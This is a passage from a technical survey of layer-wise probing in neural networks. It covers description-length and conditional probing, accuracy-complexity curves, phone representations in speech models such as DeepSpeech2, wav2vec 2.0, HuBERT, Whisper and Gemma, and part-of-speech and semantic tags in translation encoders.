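| Semantic roles | 91.9 | 84.4 | 212 | 365 | 381 |
| Coreference | 92.9 | 90.7 | 51 | 65 | 60 |

For POS tags, the random network's accuracy is only 2.1 points lower, but its code is 53% longer. This comparison understates how well accuracy separates the two networks, because the error rate almost doubles, from 2.2% to 4.3%. Description length is more informative for semantic roles. The random layer's code is hardly shorter than layer 0's, even though its accuracy is 3.3 points higher (84.4% versus 81.1%). Its activations contain useful context, but a probe needs many examples to learn to use it.

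The trained network didn't always have the shorter code. For coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing), the variational code was 56,800 bits long for the trained second layer and 54,300 for the random one.

#### Limits of description length

The variational code needs a prior, an assumption made before training about which weights are likely. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) objects that researchers can change the result by changing the prior. The online code doesn't have this problem, but researchers still have to choose a type of probe and the block sizes.

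The code length also depends on the amount of data. As the dataset grows, the early blocks, where the probe is still learning, make up a smaller share of the total. With enough data, the code length per label approaches the cross-entropy of a fully trained probe, and how much data the probe needed to learn the property from a given layer has almost no effect on it. Code lengths are therefore comparable only between layers probed with the same examples in the same blocks.

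Some evidence links description length to networks' behavior. Belinkov cites a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, who found that description length correlates with whether a network's predictions are consistent with a property.

### Conditional probing

Researchers often subtract layer 0's score from a higher layer's score to measure what the higher layer contributes. This can be misleading if the higher layer has lost information that layer 0 contains. Hewitt and colleagues imagine a layer that encodes a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word. Such a layer would encode "book" as a verb but contain nothing about ordinary nouns. It would score below layer 0, because most words have their usual part of speech, even though it contains exactly the information that layer 0 lacks.

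Conditional probing gives the probe both layers at once. Researchers train one probe on layer 0's vector joined to the higher layer's vector, and another on layer 0's vector joined to a vector of zeros. The difference in cross-entropy between them estimates the conditional usable information,

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R),

where B is the vector from layer 0 and R the one from the higher layer. The higher layer loses nothing for lacking information that B already supplies, and gets no credit for repeating it.

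Hewitt and colleagues applied this to RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer similar to BERT, using linear probes and 17 part-of-speech tags. The table gives the cross-entropy in bits for some layers, so lower is better in the second and third columns.

| Layer | Layer alone | Together with layer 0 | Added to layer 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.145 | 0.141 | 0.194 |
| 4 | 0.117 | 0.109 | 0.226 |
| 8 | 0.129 | 0.108 | 0.227 |
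| 12 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.219 |

When each layer is probed alone, part-of-speech information is easiest to read from layer 4 and becomes harder to read after that. With layer 0 added, layer 8 is the best, but the shift means little because layers 4 and 8 differ by only 0.001 bits, and layers 3 to 11 are all between 0.108 and 0.111. The important change is in the upper layers, where cross-entropy rises by 0.044 bits from layer 4 to layer 12 for the layers alone but by only 0.007 with layer 0 added. The part-of-speech information that the upper layers lose was therefore mostly in the word vector already, and they keep nearly all of what the network computed from context.

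The effect of adding layer 0 depends on the property. It somewhat reduced the differences between layers for grammatical relations, but didn't change the pattern for named entities or for whether a sentence is positive or negative.

Conditional probing also bears on the question Hewitt and Liang left open about ELMo. Layer 1 adds 0.22 bits of information about the 17 part-of-speech tags to what layer 0 provides, and layer 2 adds 0.20. Without conditioning, they exceed layer 0 by 0.20 and 0.16 bits. Layer 1 remains ahead of layer 2, as it was in accuracy and description length, but part of its unconditioned lead over layer 2 came from preserving the identity of the word.

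### Accuracy–complexity curves

Pimentel and colleagues argue that choosing one probe in advance is a mistake. If researchers care only about accuracy, they'll use the most powerful probe, and the data-processing argument applies. If they care only about simplicity, the best input is a one-hot vector, which identifies only the word, because a very simple probe can't use much else.

Pimentel and colleagues propose training many probes and plotting their accuracy against their complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and the Pareto optimal probes form a curve. They summarise the curve with the area under it, called the Pareto hypervolume, but advise against reporting this number without the curve.

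"Pareto Probing: Trading Off Accuracy for Complexity" measures a probe's complexity in several ways. For linear probes, it uses either the rank of the weight matrix, which is the number of independent directions in the activation that the probe can use, or the nuclear norm, which also takes the size of the weights into account. For MLP probes, it shuffles the labels of the training set and measures how many of them the probe can memorise. Unlike in a control task, the same word can get different labels, and the probe is scored on the training set itself.

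Surprisingly, linear probes predicted part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish more accurately from either one-hot or fastText vectors than from BERT representations, at every level of probe complexity as measured by the nuclear norm. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the task, which they consider too easy to show what context contributes.

In full dependency parsing, the probe has to find the head of every word. The hypervolume for English was 0.57 with BERT, 0.40 with fastText and 0.32 with one-hot vectors. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText scored slightly higher in Marathi, with 0.27 to BERT's 0.25.

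The experiments compared different networks and embeddings, not the layers of one network, but the method would work the same way for layers. If one layer's curve is above another's at every complexity, that layer ranks higher whichever probe researchers choose, but if the curves cross, the ranking depends on how complex a probe they allow.

### Choosing a measure

The right measure depends on the question. The last column of the table gives the number of training runs each measure requires for a network with 13 layers, including layer 0, if researchers have already chosen a probe for every measure except the curves.

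| Measure | Question | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Usable information | How well can this kind of probe predict the label from each layer? | 13 |
| Gain over a control function | How much does each layer add to the word's identity, given a powerful probe? | 14 |
| Conditional probing | What does each layer contain that layer 0 doesn't? | 13 |
| Online description length | How much effort does it take to learn the labels from each layer? | 130 |
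| Accuracy–complexity curve | Does the ranking of the layers depend on the size of the probe? | 1,300 |

The figure for the curves assumes 50 MLP probes per layer, as in *Pareto Probing*, each trained once on real labels and once on shuffled ones. Measuring the gain would take a similar number of runs, 700, if researchers searched through 50 probes for each estimate.

The online code takes less computation than you might expect from its 130 runs. Voita and Titov's blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data, so each layer needs ten probes, the last of which is trained on half the data. The ten training sets together contain about as many examples as the full dataset, so one pass through all of them takes about as much computation as one pass for an ordinary probe. The variational code needs only one probe per layer, but researchers have to change the probe's layers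 and loss, and Voita and Titov trained theirs for 200 passes through the data.

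## Worked case: phones in speech networks

A speech recogniser that learns to output letters never receives phone labels, and English spelling is a poor substitute for them. To write "bought", for example, it has to output a silent "g". Belinkov and Glass tested whether such a recogniser represents phones anyway, and in which layers.

### DeepSpeech2 layer by layer

DeepSpeech2 takes in a spectrogram with 161 frequency values per frame. Two convolutional layers come first, then seven recurrent layers that process the recording in both directions. The output layer chooses among 29 symbols: the 26 letters, a space, an apostrophe and a blank. It outputs one symbol per time step, and merging repeats and then deleting blanks gives the text, so that s, s, e, blank, e becomes "see". The training loss, known as connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is

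L = −log Σ_π Π_t p_t(π_t).

Here π is any sequence of symbols that reduces to the correct text, and p_t(π_t) is the probability the network assigns to the sequence's symbol at step t. Because the loss sums over all these sequences, it rewards the right letters in the right order but doesn't specify when each letter has to appear.

Belinkov and Glass used a copy of the network trained on LibriSpeech, a corpus of about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. The network got 12% of words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test set. For each layer, they trained an MLP probe with 500 hidden units to predict which of TIMIT's 60 phones the speaker was uttering at each time step. Always guessing "s", the most common phone, would be right 7.25% of the time.

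The probe did fairly well on the spectrogram itself. Accuracy rose at the first convolution and dropped sharply at the second. It then climbed through the recurrent layers to 33.67% at the fifth and fell again in the last two. Linear probes were less accurate overall but showed a similar pattern across layers.

The size of the drop at the second convolution surprised Belinkov and Glass, who suggest that the convolution's window may extend across phone boundaries. One activation after this layer covers about 320 milliseconds of sound, which supports their suggestion. English phonemes last around 65 milliseconds on average (Huo and Dunbar, 2026, *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*), so the activation mixes information about roughly five of them. The 320-millisecond figure assumes that the windows of both convolutions are 11 steps long in time. The paper gives these lengths as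 41 and 21 steps, but the layer widths are correct only if those are the sizes in frequency. For the first layer, (161 − 41)/2 + 1 = 61 frequency positions, and 61 times 32 channels gives its 1,952 outputs.

Belinkov and Glass propose that accuracy falls in the last layers because spelling a word like "bought" requires relations between distant letters, which the upper layers represent at the expense of local sound. They contrast this with earlier feed-forward networks trained to recognise phonemes, where phonemes became easier to decode with each layer. In those networks, the probe predicts the same labels the network was trained to predict, as in Alain and Bengio's image classifiers.

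### Checks on the profile

The convolutions have strides of two steps, so they leave only one activation per 40 milliseconds. In the version without strides, accuracy still dropped sharply at the second convolution, so the coarser time steps can't be the main reason for that drop. Accuracy became smoother across the recurrent layers. However, these layers had learned their weights on steps of 40 milliseconds and now received steps of 10, so this version isn't quite the network that was trained.

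The CTC loss lets the network store information slightly later than the sound, so a probe that reads one time step may also miss some of it. Giving the probe a window of neighbouring frames raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points. The accuracy profile across the layers kept its shape, but the fall at the top was somewhat milder, so delays may explain a little of that fall.

Another possibility is that the upper layers replace individual phones with broader categories. To test this, Belinkov and Glass grouped the phones into six classes: vowels, semivowels, nasals, fricatives, stops and affricates. Accuracy was much higher, as expected with six labels instead of 60, but the spectrogram and the first convolution again gave the best results, so the test did not support this idea.

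For most classes, the probe on the fifth recurrent layer did worse than the probe on the spectrogram, but it was better at recognising affricates, the sounds at the start of "chip" and "jump", and at telling them apart. The "j" sound was even easier to recognise at the seventh layer. An affricate begins like a stop and ends like a fricative, so a single 20-millisecond frame may capture only one of these parts, and the context that blurs other phones helps here. The fifth-layer probe was also better than the spectrogram probe at distinguishing one nasal from another, but worse at distinguishing nasals from other sounds.

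The blank symbol could also have distorted the results, because CTC networks tend to output letters in short spikes with blanks in between, and activations at the blanks might contain less information about the sound. With the original strides, the probe was most accurate where the network output a blank, but blanks made up only 5% of the time steps. Without strides, they made up more than half, and the probe was less accurate on them than on the rest.

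Belinkov and Glass also probed DeepSpeech2-light, which has five LSTM layers of 600 numbers each instead of seven simple recurrent layers of 1,760. It recognises speech less accurately, getting 15% of words wrong, yet the probe scored 37.77% on its best layer, the third LSTM. The probe did better on the larger network's convolutions, by about 1 point at the first and 4 at the second. Belinkov and Glass take this to mean that a deeper network represents phones in its lower layers and uses its upper layers more for sequences of letters.

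### Unequal comparisons between layers

The layers of DeepSpeech2 differ in width, and the strides leave fewer frames to train on after each convolution. The table shows how this affects a probe that has 500 hidden units and classifies 60 phones. The probe's number of parameters depends on the width of the layer.

| Layer | Numbers per activation | Probe parameters | Training frames | Frames per parameter |
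|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 161 | 111,060 | 988,012 | 8.9 |
| First convolution | 1,952 | 1,006,560 | 493,983 | 0.49 |
| Second convolution | 1,312 | 686,560 | 233,916 | 0.34 |
| Recurrent, DeepSpeech2 | 1,760 | 910,560 | 233,916 | 0.26 |
| LSTM, DeepSpeech2-light | 600 | 330,560 | 233,916 | 0.71 |

The probe on a recurrent layer has about eight times as many parameters as the probe on the spectrogram, and about a quarter as many training frames. These differences can raise or lower its accuracy. The wider activation gives the probe more features to use, but with so few frames per parameter it can also fit noise more easily.

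None of this affects comparisons among the seven recurrent layers, which have the same width and the same frames, so the rise to the fifth layer and the fall after it are the safest findings. The fall is probably better evidence of the effect of training, because the architecture alone may produce some of the rise. Chrupała and colleagues' local probes did better in the higher layers of recurrent networks even when the weights were random.

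The drop at the second convolution is also fairly secure. It remained when the strides were removed, and the layer's smaller width probably doesn't explain it. The layer is a third narrower than the first convolution but still eight times as wide as the spectrogram, on which the probe did well.

The claim that the lowest layers represent phones best is less certain, because the probe on the spectrogram had about 35 times as many frames per parameter as the probe on a recurrent layer. A probe trained on more speech might narrow the gap. The comparison between the two recognisers is weaker still. They differ in depth, width and type of recurrent unit, and the probe on the smaller one had nearly three times as many frames per parameter, so the lead of 4.1 points can't be attributed to depth.

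### Letters, phonemes and Arabic

Because DeepSpeech2 learns to output letters, its last layers might lose phonetic information as they turn sounds into spelling. To test this, Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019) trained one set of probes to predict phonemes and another to predict letters (*Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*). They used DeepSpeech2-light for English and trained the same architecture on 700 hours of Arabic television.

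TIMIT has no Arabic, so the labels came from forced alignment, in which an older kind of recogniser uses the transcript to determine when each sound occurs. These timings are less precise than TIMIT's hand-made ones. Even so, accuracy followed the same pattern across layers in all three datasets (two English and one Arabic). It rose at the first convolution, fell sharply at the second, then rose steadily until it fell at the last LSTM layer. The table gives the relative fall in accuracy from the second-to-last LSTM layer to the last.

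| Dataset | Phonemes | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| TED talks (English) | 6.36% | 5.05% |
| LibriSpeech (English) | 5.49% | 4.35% |
| Al Jazeera broadcasts (Arabic) | 12.94% | 10.60% |

At the last layer, probe accuracy falls slightly less for letters than for phonemes, so that layer does favour spelling a little. But the network learned to output letters, and accuracy on them still falls nearly as much. The shift from sound to spelling can therefore explain only a small part of the drop in phoneme accuracy.

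Belinkov and colleagues also tested the idea that the upper layers lose local information but gain information about distant sounds. They trained probes to predict the phoneme up to three places before or after the current one. If the idea were right, accuracy at the last layer should fall less for distant phonemes. For Arabic, it fell by 2% to 6% for phonemes two or three places ahead, compared with 14% for earlier ones. For English, it fell by only 1.4% three places ahead but by 12% two places ahead. These results are too inconsistent to show whether the idea is right.

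A different result supports the idea better. On LibriSpeech, adding seven frames on each side of the current one raised accuracy by about 20 points in the first two LSTM layers but by only 14 or 15 in the last three. The upper layers' activations probably already contained some of the information in the extra frames.

Future phonemes were much harder to predict than past ones at every layer. Belinkov and colleagues attribute this to LSTMs that run only forwards in time. (The 2017 paper describes the same network's LSTMs as running in both directions, but a network like that should have no such trouble with the future.)

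The layer profiles for particular kinds of sound were similar in the two languages. For consonants made with the lips, the English and Arabic profiles had a correlation of 0.98, even though only the English group includes "f" and "v". The correlation was lowest, at 0.16, for sounds made in the throat at the glottis, where Arabic has a glottal stop as well as "h" and the English phoneme set has only "h".

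### Networks trained on unlabelled speech

Many speech systems now build on networks that learned from recordings without transcripts. In wav2vec 2.0, seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into one vector per 20 milliseconds, and 12 or 24 transformer layers process these vectors. During training, stretches of the sound are hidden, and the network has to pick the right target for each hidden frame from a set that also contains targets from other hidden frames of the same recording. The targets are simplified versions of the convolutional layers' output.

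HuBERT has the same architecture but learns to predict a cluster number for each masked frame. In the first stage, the clusters come from standard acoustic features. In the second, a new network starts from random weights and predicts clusters of the first network's sixth-layer activations. WavLM also predicts clusters of HuBERT's activations, but from recordings with added noise or overlapping speakers.

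#### Correlation instead of classifiers

Much of the work on these networks doesn't train a classifier. Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, wanted to avoid the cost of training probes and the dependence on design choices that comes with them. One of their measures is canonical correlation analysis (CCA). Given activations x and a second set of vectors y, it finds the weights v and w that maximise

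corr(vᵀx, wᵀy).

After the first pair of weights, canonical correlation analysis finds further pairs whose weighted sums are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The score is a weighted average of the correlations between the two sums in each pair. The vectors y can be spectrogram features, word embeddings or one-hot phone labels.

With phone labels, CCA resembles a linear probe, since both find weighted sums of the activation's entries that vary with the label. The version Pasad and colleagues used gives more weight to directions that account for more of the activation. A phone distinction that is perfectly readable but accounts for little of the activation can therefore score lower than it would with a probe.

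They also measured mutual information by grouping the activations into 500 clusters and calculating how much knowing the cluster number reduces uncertainty about the phone. Clustering discards most of the detail in an activation, so layers can score differently despite the data-processing argument from the previous section. The score depends on how closely the clusters correspond to phones.

#### The profile of wav2vec 2.0

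In the 12-layer wav2vec 2.0, phones were most prominent around layers 6 and 7. In the 24-layer version trained on 60,000 hours of speech, the early layers correlated strongly with spectrogram features. Phone information peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19, with a dip in the layers where word information was strongest. Word identity was high from layer 12 to 18, and the correlation with GloVe embeddings, which reflect word meaning, was highest from layer 14 to 16. The 24-layer version trained on 960 hours had no such dip, which suggests that the dip comes from the amount of training data rather than the network's size.

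Towards the top layers, the activations again became more similar to the convolutional layers' output. Pasad and colleagues compare this to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Training requires the last layers to identify a target close to the original sound, so abstract information is less useful there.

The last two layers often broke the trend of the layers below them, but only when the recording was complete. When parts of the recording were hidden, as in training, these layers' activations for the hidden parts contained more phone and word information than they did with the complete recording. Researchers normally probe complete recordings, which may score these two layers too low.

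#### The training target and the last layers

*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the comparison to 11 networks. In those trained to recover local features of the sound, such as wav2vec 2.0, phone and word information peaked in the middle layers and dropped at the top. In HuBERT and WavLM, which predict clusters of a middle layer's activations, this information was concentrated in higher layers. In a network with random weights, the activations hardly changed from one transformer layer to the next, so the architecture doesn't explain these patterns.

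Huo and Dunbar later found the same contrast with linear probes. For the 12-layer networks, the table gives the percentage of frames whose phoneme the probe identified. The most common phoneme accounts for 11.6% of frames.

| Network | Last convolution | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 11 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 46 | 70 | 77 | 85 | 87 | 87 | 87 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 51 | 72 | 81 | 84 | 84 | 74 | 74 |

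HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 differ in their training targets and in the form of their training task (classifying a frame or picking out the right target). An earlier study by Huo and Dunbar, *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025), separated the effects of these two differences. They trained four versions of HuBERT, combining either its usual task or wav2vec 2.0's with either first-stage or second-stage targets. After layer 9, the correlation with phonemes fell steeply only in the two networks trained on first-stage targets. The form of the task made no comparable difference.

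Second-stage networks also benefit indirectly from the first network's training, so Huo and Dunbar trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for twice as long. It still behaved like the first-stage networks, so the content of the targets appears to matter most. Clusters of acoustic features contain much information that is irrelevant to phonemes, and the last layers have to restore it.

Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, reached the same conclusion with MLP probes on TIMIT. After 250,000 training updates, the best layer for phonemes was layer 5 in HuBERT's first stage and layer 9 in its second. Linear probes gave the same best layers, so the shift doesn't depend on the probe's hidden layer. F1 in their HuBERT fell slightly, from about 0.75 in layers 7 to 10 to 0.72 in the last two. Huo and Dunbar's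 accuracies show no such decline, but the two studies used different recordings, measures and copies of the network.

Affricates gained the most of any class between the two stages, rising by 0.18 to an F1 of 0.78. This agrees with the 2017 result for DeepSpeech2, although Tanibata and colleagues compared layer 5 of one network with layer 9 of another, so depth isn't the only difference. They also found that absolute pitch was easiest to read from layer 1 throughout training, and that the middle layers were best for reading whether the pitch was high or low for the speaker.

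*[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]* (2026) tests whether differences between phones add up like vectors. "D" and "t" differ only in whether the vocal cords vibrate, as do "b" and "p", so adding the difference between "d" and "t" to "p" should give something close to "b". The success rate peaks twice in the middle layers and is highest at the final layer. A final layer can therefore arrange phones most regularly even if a classifier identifies them best from another layer.

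#### Words or just their sounds

A probe that identifies words may only be recognising their phonemes, since "cat" is the only common word with its sequence of sounds. To test this, Huo and Dunbar (2026) fitted a linear model that predicts each activation from its phoneme, then subtracted the prediction. This is roughly the same as removing the phoneme's average activation. In layer 9 of HuBERT, the subtraction reduced a probe's accuracy on phonemes from 86% to 28%.

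The probe for word identity still did poorly on the convolutional layers and best at layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and 7 and 8 of wav2vec 2.0. Removing the average for each sequence of three phonemes substantially lowered accuracy in these layers for words of three to six phonemes, but accuracy stayed well above what the sequence alone would allow. The middle layers thus contain information that identifies the word beyond its local sounds. This doesn't show that they represent the word's meaning, because a longer stretch of sound would also identify the word.

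### Speaker identity

Speaker identity is a useful contrast to phones because a recogniser can usually ignore it. In Huo and Dunbar's 2025 study, the correlation with speaker identity followed the opposite pattern to the correlation with phonemes. It was highest in the final layers of the first-stage networks, dropped in the final layers of the second-stage networks, and fell further with a third stage.

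They suggest two reasons. The acoustic features used to form the first clusters already partly separate speech sounds from the speaker's voice, and each LibriSpeech recording contains a single speaker, so the network never has to compare two voices within one input. Repeated clustering may then favour whatever the middle layers of the previous network emphasised.

A speaker profile also depends on how researchers split the data. They can test a phone probe on speakers who weren't in its training set, but a speaker probe can only identify speakers who were. A high score therefore shows only that the layer distinguishes the voices in that set, and it may also reflect recording conditions if these differ between speakers.

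### Whisper and language models that take speech

Whisper was trained on about 680,000 hours of transcribed speech. Its encoder turns a recording into vectors, and its decoder uses them to produce text. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) compares Whisper-small's encoder with the version of wav2vec 2.0 that has the same width and number of transformer layers (12). The paper studies words such as "test" in African American English, whose speakers often drop the final consonant.

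One MLP probe classified whether the speaker had dropped the consonant. With wav2vec 2.0, accuracy peaked at layer 5, rose again around layer 9 and then declined. With Whisper, it rose and then stayed roughly level. The second probe, trained only on the "n" of reduced forms, classified words as ending in "nt" or "nd". Its accuracy was highest around layer 9 for both networks, at 93.5% for wav2vec 2.0 and 95% for Whisper, and fell less in the last layers with Whisper.

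Mojarad and Tang conclude that the reduced forms retain cues to the missing consonant. That may be right, but they report separating the training and test sets by speaker, not by word. A probe could therefore identify a word like "want" from its context and predict the ending it learned for that word in training. An automatic aligner also labelled which consonants were missing, so the first probe's score measures agreement with the aligner. The experiment covers only a few consonant clusters and can't replace a profile of the full set of phones.

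*Beyond Transcription* (2025) examines Whisper's layers without a probe, by skipping the top of the 32-layer encoder and passing a lower layer's output directly to the decoder. In around 60% of the samples, the decoder began to repeat itself from layer 27. Correct, fluent transcriptions appeared only at layers 31 and 32. Even if phones are easiest to read in the middle of this encoder, as in the other networks, the decoder can't turn those layers' output into text, because it was trained on the last layer's output.

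#### Speech inside a language model

Most language models that take speech first pass it through a separate encoder, so phones may already be easy to read before the language model's first layer. Gemma-4-12B has no such encoder. It cuts the waveform into 40-millisecond frames and turns each into a vector of 3,840 numbers with a single linear step. All 48 transformer layers belong to the language model. In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, B. S. and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer using TIMIT recordings.

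This comparison avoids the problems with DeepSpeech2. Every layer has the same width, and every probe for a given property used the same frames, split and starting weights. The probes were tested on new voices, except when predicting the speaker. A control with shuffled labels was run at every layer. The table gives scores for four properties. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average, while macro-F1 gives rare and common labels equal weight.

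| Property | Measure | Best layer | Best score | Layer 24 | Layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | R² | 4 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Speaker | accuracy | 6 | 99.7% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Gender | macro-F1 | 8 | 0.998 | – | 0.998 |
| Phone (57 labels) | macro-F1 | 11 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

At layer 0, R² for pitch was −0.02, although the waveform fully determines the pitch. The same note starting a few milliseconds later produces quite different numbers, so no fixed weighted sum of them can give the pitch. By layer 4, the network has converted the information into a form a linear probe can use. For phones, the score at layer 0 was only 0.04.

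Phone scores peak in a later layer than scores for acoustic properties, as in wav2vec 2.0, but less than a quarter of the way up the network. Rahul and colleagues warn against treating the exact best layers as a sequence, because phone scores were within 5% of the maximum from layer 8 to layer 11. The speaker becomes almost impossible to identify in the upper layers, but gender remains as easy to identify as in the lower ones.

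The model received no instructions with the recordings, because a prompt before them could have influenced the activations. The upper layers might retain more information about phones if a request to transcribe came before the recording. All the probes were linear, so the decline may partly mean that the information takes a non-linear form.

In models with a separate encoder, researchers have probed more for meaning than for phones. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) reports linear probes that predict the intent of a spoken command in Qwen2.5-Omni and Kimi-Audio. Their accuracy was low up to layer 6, rose sharply at layer 7 and declined from layer 15. The time steps in such models can be too long to match a single phone label. According to *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate* (2025), each vector that reaches the language model in SALMONN represents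 340 milliseconds of speech, or roughly three to four phones.

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports a peak for phones in the middle or lower-middle layers of several kinds of network, with acoustic detail in the layers below. *Lost but not erased* (2026) reports that a phoneme probe performed best at layers 5 to 8 in networks that switched languages during training, such as from German to French. The networks differ much more above the peak. Linear probes can barely detect phones there in Gemma, while phone information declines moderately in wav2vec 2.0 and remains readable in HuBERT.

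### Using the profile to change a network

Belinkov and Glass suggested that a layer profile could guide the joint training on phonemes and text that Toshniwal and colleagues had recently proposed. One way to do this is to attach a phone classifier to a middle layer while the recogniser learns to transcribe speech. Unlike a probe, this classifier sends its error back into the network, so the layers below it learn to make phones easier to classify, while the layers above can still learn spelling.

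Researchers can't tell from the profile alone where best to put the classifier. A layer where phones are already easy to read might be a good place for the extra training, or might need it least. Adding the classifier also changes the profile, so researchers would have to train the recogniser with the classifier at several depths and compare the transcriptions.

Pasad and colleagues did test a change of this kind in 2021. The last layers of wav2vec 2.0 contained less phone and word information than the middle ones, and they changed the most when the network was trained further to transcribe speech. This suggested that the last layers' weights were a poor starting point, so the researchers replaced them with random ones before the further training. With ten minutes of transcribed speech, resetting the last three layers reduced the word error rate on the clean test set from 49.0% to 44.1%.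 With ten hours, resetting only the last layer reduced it from 11.3% to 10.9%.

Their later study found that the profile can also help researchers choose a layer for other tasks. The correlation between a layer's word score and its usefulness for speech recognition and language understanding averaged 0.90. For speech recognition, the best single layer often beat a learned mixture of all the layers. But recognisers trained on layer 22 or layer 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 failed to learn at all, even though both layers had a fairly good phone score of 0.6.

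## Worked case: word classes and meaning in translation networks

A translation network receives words directly, whereas a speech recogniser must identify them from audio. A probe can therefore predict most parts of speech from the word vectors alone, so the important measure is how much the higher layers improve on that baseline. The MIT and Qatar group studied this in two 2017 papers, one on word structure and one that added semantic tags, and published a larger study in 2019.

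### Word structure in two-layer encoders

For the first study, Belinkov and colleagues trained LSTM translators on TED talks, from Arabic, German, French and Czech into English and from Arabic into Hebrew and German. The encoder and decoder had two layers each. For every word of the translation, an attention step gave the decoder a new weighted average of the encoder's activations. The probe was an MLP with 500 hidden units. It learned to predict either tags that automatic taggers had assigned to the talks or, for Arabic and German, tags that people had assigned to other texts.

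The table gives the probe's accuracy (%) on automatic tags for translators into English.

| Source language | Label | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | POS | 91.1 | 93.6 | 93.5 |
| German | morphology | 87.6 | 89.5 | 88.7 |
| French | POS | 92.1 | 95.1 | 94.6 |
| Czech | POS | 76.3 | 77.0 | 75.7 |

(Czech scores are low because its tag set has 368 tags.)

Layer 1 scores higher than layer 2 in every row, by 0.1 to 1.3 points. Belinkov and colleagues report the same order for translation networks that take characters instead of whole words as input. Their appendix lists Czech at 79.1% for layer 1 and 80.6% for layer 2, but these two figures are probably swapped, because the main text gives 79.10% in a table whose other German, French and Czech scores are from layer 2.

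A second layer did improve the translations. From Arabic into Hebrew, two-layer translators scored 1.11 BLEU points higher than one-layer translators with word input and 0.56 points higher with character input. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. Belinkov and colleagues suggested that lower layers represent word structure while higher layers focus more on meaning. The claim about higher layers was a guess, since none of their probes tested for meaning. The guess also isn't needed to reconcile the better translations with the probe results, because the second layer can use parts of speech from the first without passing them on in an equally readable form.

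#### Characters and words

In a word-based translator, each word in the vocabulary has its own vector, and all other words share one. A character-based translator computes a word's vector from its spelling, using convolutions that cover six characters at a time. The character-based version had higher POS accuracy for every language pair. For the Arabic–English translator, accuracy rose from 89.62% to 95.35% on the automatic tags and from 80.31% to 93.66% on the hand-assigned ones, and the BLEU score rose from 24.7 to 28.4.

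The gain was probably larger on the hand-assigned tags because they label other kinds of text, which contain more words missing from the translator's training data. With the Arabic–Hebrew translator, characters added 14.3 points overall but 37.6 points on those words. Characters helped less with words that occurred more often in training.

Arabic spelling contains many clues to grammar. The definite article is a prefix, *al-*, and most plurals have a typical ending. Probes on the word-based translator often misclassified nouns with an article as nouns without one, while probes on the character-based translator rarely did.

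#### Networks that copy

Belinkov and colleagues also trained autoencoders, which had the same architecture as the translators but learned to reproduce the input sentence. An Arabic autoencoder copied the test sentences almost perfectly, yet classifiers predicted tags less accurately from its activations than from the translators' activations. For German, POS accuracy was 93.5% with a translator into English, 92.7% with a translator into Arabic and 89.3% with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's score was also below the 91.1% for layer 0 of the translator into English.

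Copying a word only requires identifying it, but translating "book" may also require knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. Zhang and Bowman's results are consistent with this, since their network trained to reproduce sentences did worse on part-of-speech tagging than one with random weights.

### Semantic tags in four-layer encoders

The second study tested the guess about meaning. Belinkov and colleagues used United Nations documents in six languages to train translation networks from English into each of the other five, with the same 2 million English sentences each time. The encoders had four layers and read from left to right. MLP probes then predicted POS tags and semantic tags from the encoders' activations for English text. The table gives the probes' accuracy (%) at the first and last layers.

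| Target language | POS, layer 1 | POS, layer 4 | Change | Semantic, layer 1 | Semantic, layer 4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 92.4 | 92.1 | −0.3 | 87.9 | 88.3 | +0.4 |
| Spanish | 91.9 | 92.4 | +0.5 | 87.7 | 88.6 | +0.9 |
| French | 92.1 | 92.5 | +0.4 | 87.8 | 88.4 | +0.6 |
| Russian | 92.1 | 92.0 | −0.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 | +0.2 |
| Chinese | 91.5 | 90.5 | −1.0 | 87.7 | 87.7 | 0.0 |

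Relative to the bounds for each task, semantic scores of around 88% are better than POS scores of around 92%. The lower bound, giving every word its most frequent tag, gets 91.95% of the POS tags right but only 82.00% of the semantic tags. The upper bound, an encoder-decoder trained directly on the tags, reached 95.55% on POS tags and 91.41% on semantic tags. The best POS score, 92.5%, covers about 15% of the distance between the two bounds, while the best semantic score, 88.6%, covers about 70%.

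Half of the 20 POS scores from layers 1 to 4 are below the most-frequent-tag baseline, even though the encoders added context (layer 0 scored only about 88%). The POS tags come from newspaper text, and many of its words were probably missing from a vocabulary built on United Nations documents. All unknown words share one vector, so a probe can't recover the usual tag of each one, whereas the baseline takes it from the newspaper text.

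#### How much depth adds

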